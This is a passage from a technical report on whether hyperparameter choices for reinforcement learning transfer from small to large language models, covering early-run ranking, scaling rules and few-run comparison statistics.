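| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | 0.70 |
| Pairs of models from 4 to 14 billion | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| A model from the small group and one from the large group | −0.72 to −0.13 |

A lab that tuned at 1.7 billion parameters would have tended to choose settings that did badly at 8 billion. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because two unrelated rankings of nine settings have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Still, all the correlations between the two groups were negative, and none of these results support relying on a small model to choose settings for a larger one.

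Short runs of the large model did better. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the nine settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 to 0.90 for four of the model sizes and at 0.63 for the largest. Testing nine settings this way takes about as much compute as 2.7 full runs. Because the early ranking is imperfect, it makes sense to finish training the best two or three settings, not just the top one.

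A short run can still mislead when settings affect how quickly a model learns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, found that several details, such as the curriculum and how the loss is normalised, mainly changed how efficiently a model approached its final level of performance and barely changed the level itself. Two such settings can therefore give very different results early in training but similar results at the end. For stable recipes, the researchers could predict the rest of the training curve from its early part. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. This saves half of a very long run, but it doesn't show that a good setting will also work for another model.

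Rules for adjusting hyperparameters with scale may eventually help more than copying the same values. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) develops such rules for pretraining language models and finds that the best values for short training runs need adjusting for longer ones. The fitted rules for SAC similarly adjust hyperparameters as the updates-to-data ratio changes. For reinforcement learning in general, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly did not test its predictions on larger experiments.

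### Spending a handful of runs

Randomly sampling settings still works with very few runs if both agents use the same sampled settings. With the spreads assumed in the previous section, a comparison using six seeds per agent at one setting could detect a difference of about 16 points, and one using six shared settings could detect a difference of about 22. Both figures are optimistic for such small samples. Six shared settings also allow a one-sided p-value as low as 1/64.

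Reporting every run requires no extra training. The per-seed results for Cue-GRPO show that its single-attempt gain came from one seed, and the 15 old Greek models together produced a result that no single pair of runs could have supported. Other labs can pool published scores in the same way if the scores include failed runs and come with their settings.
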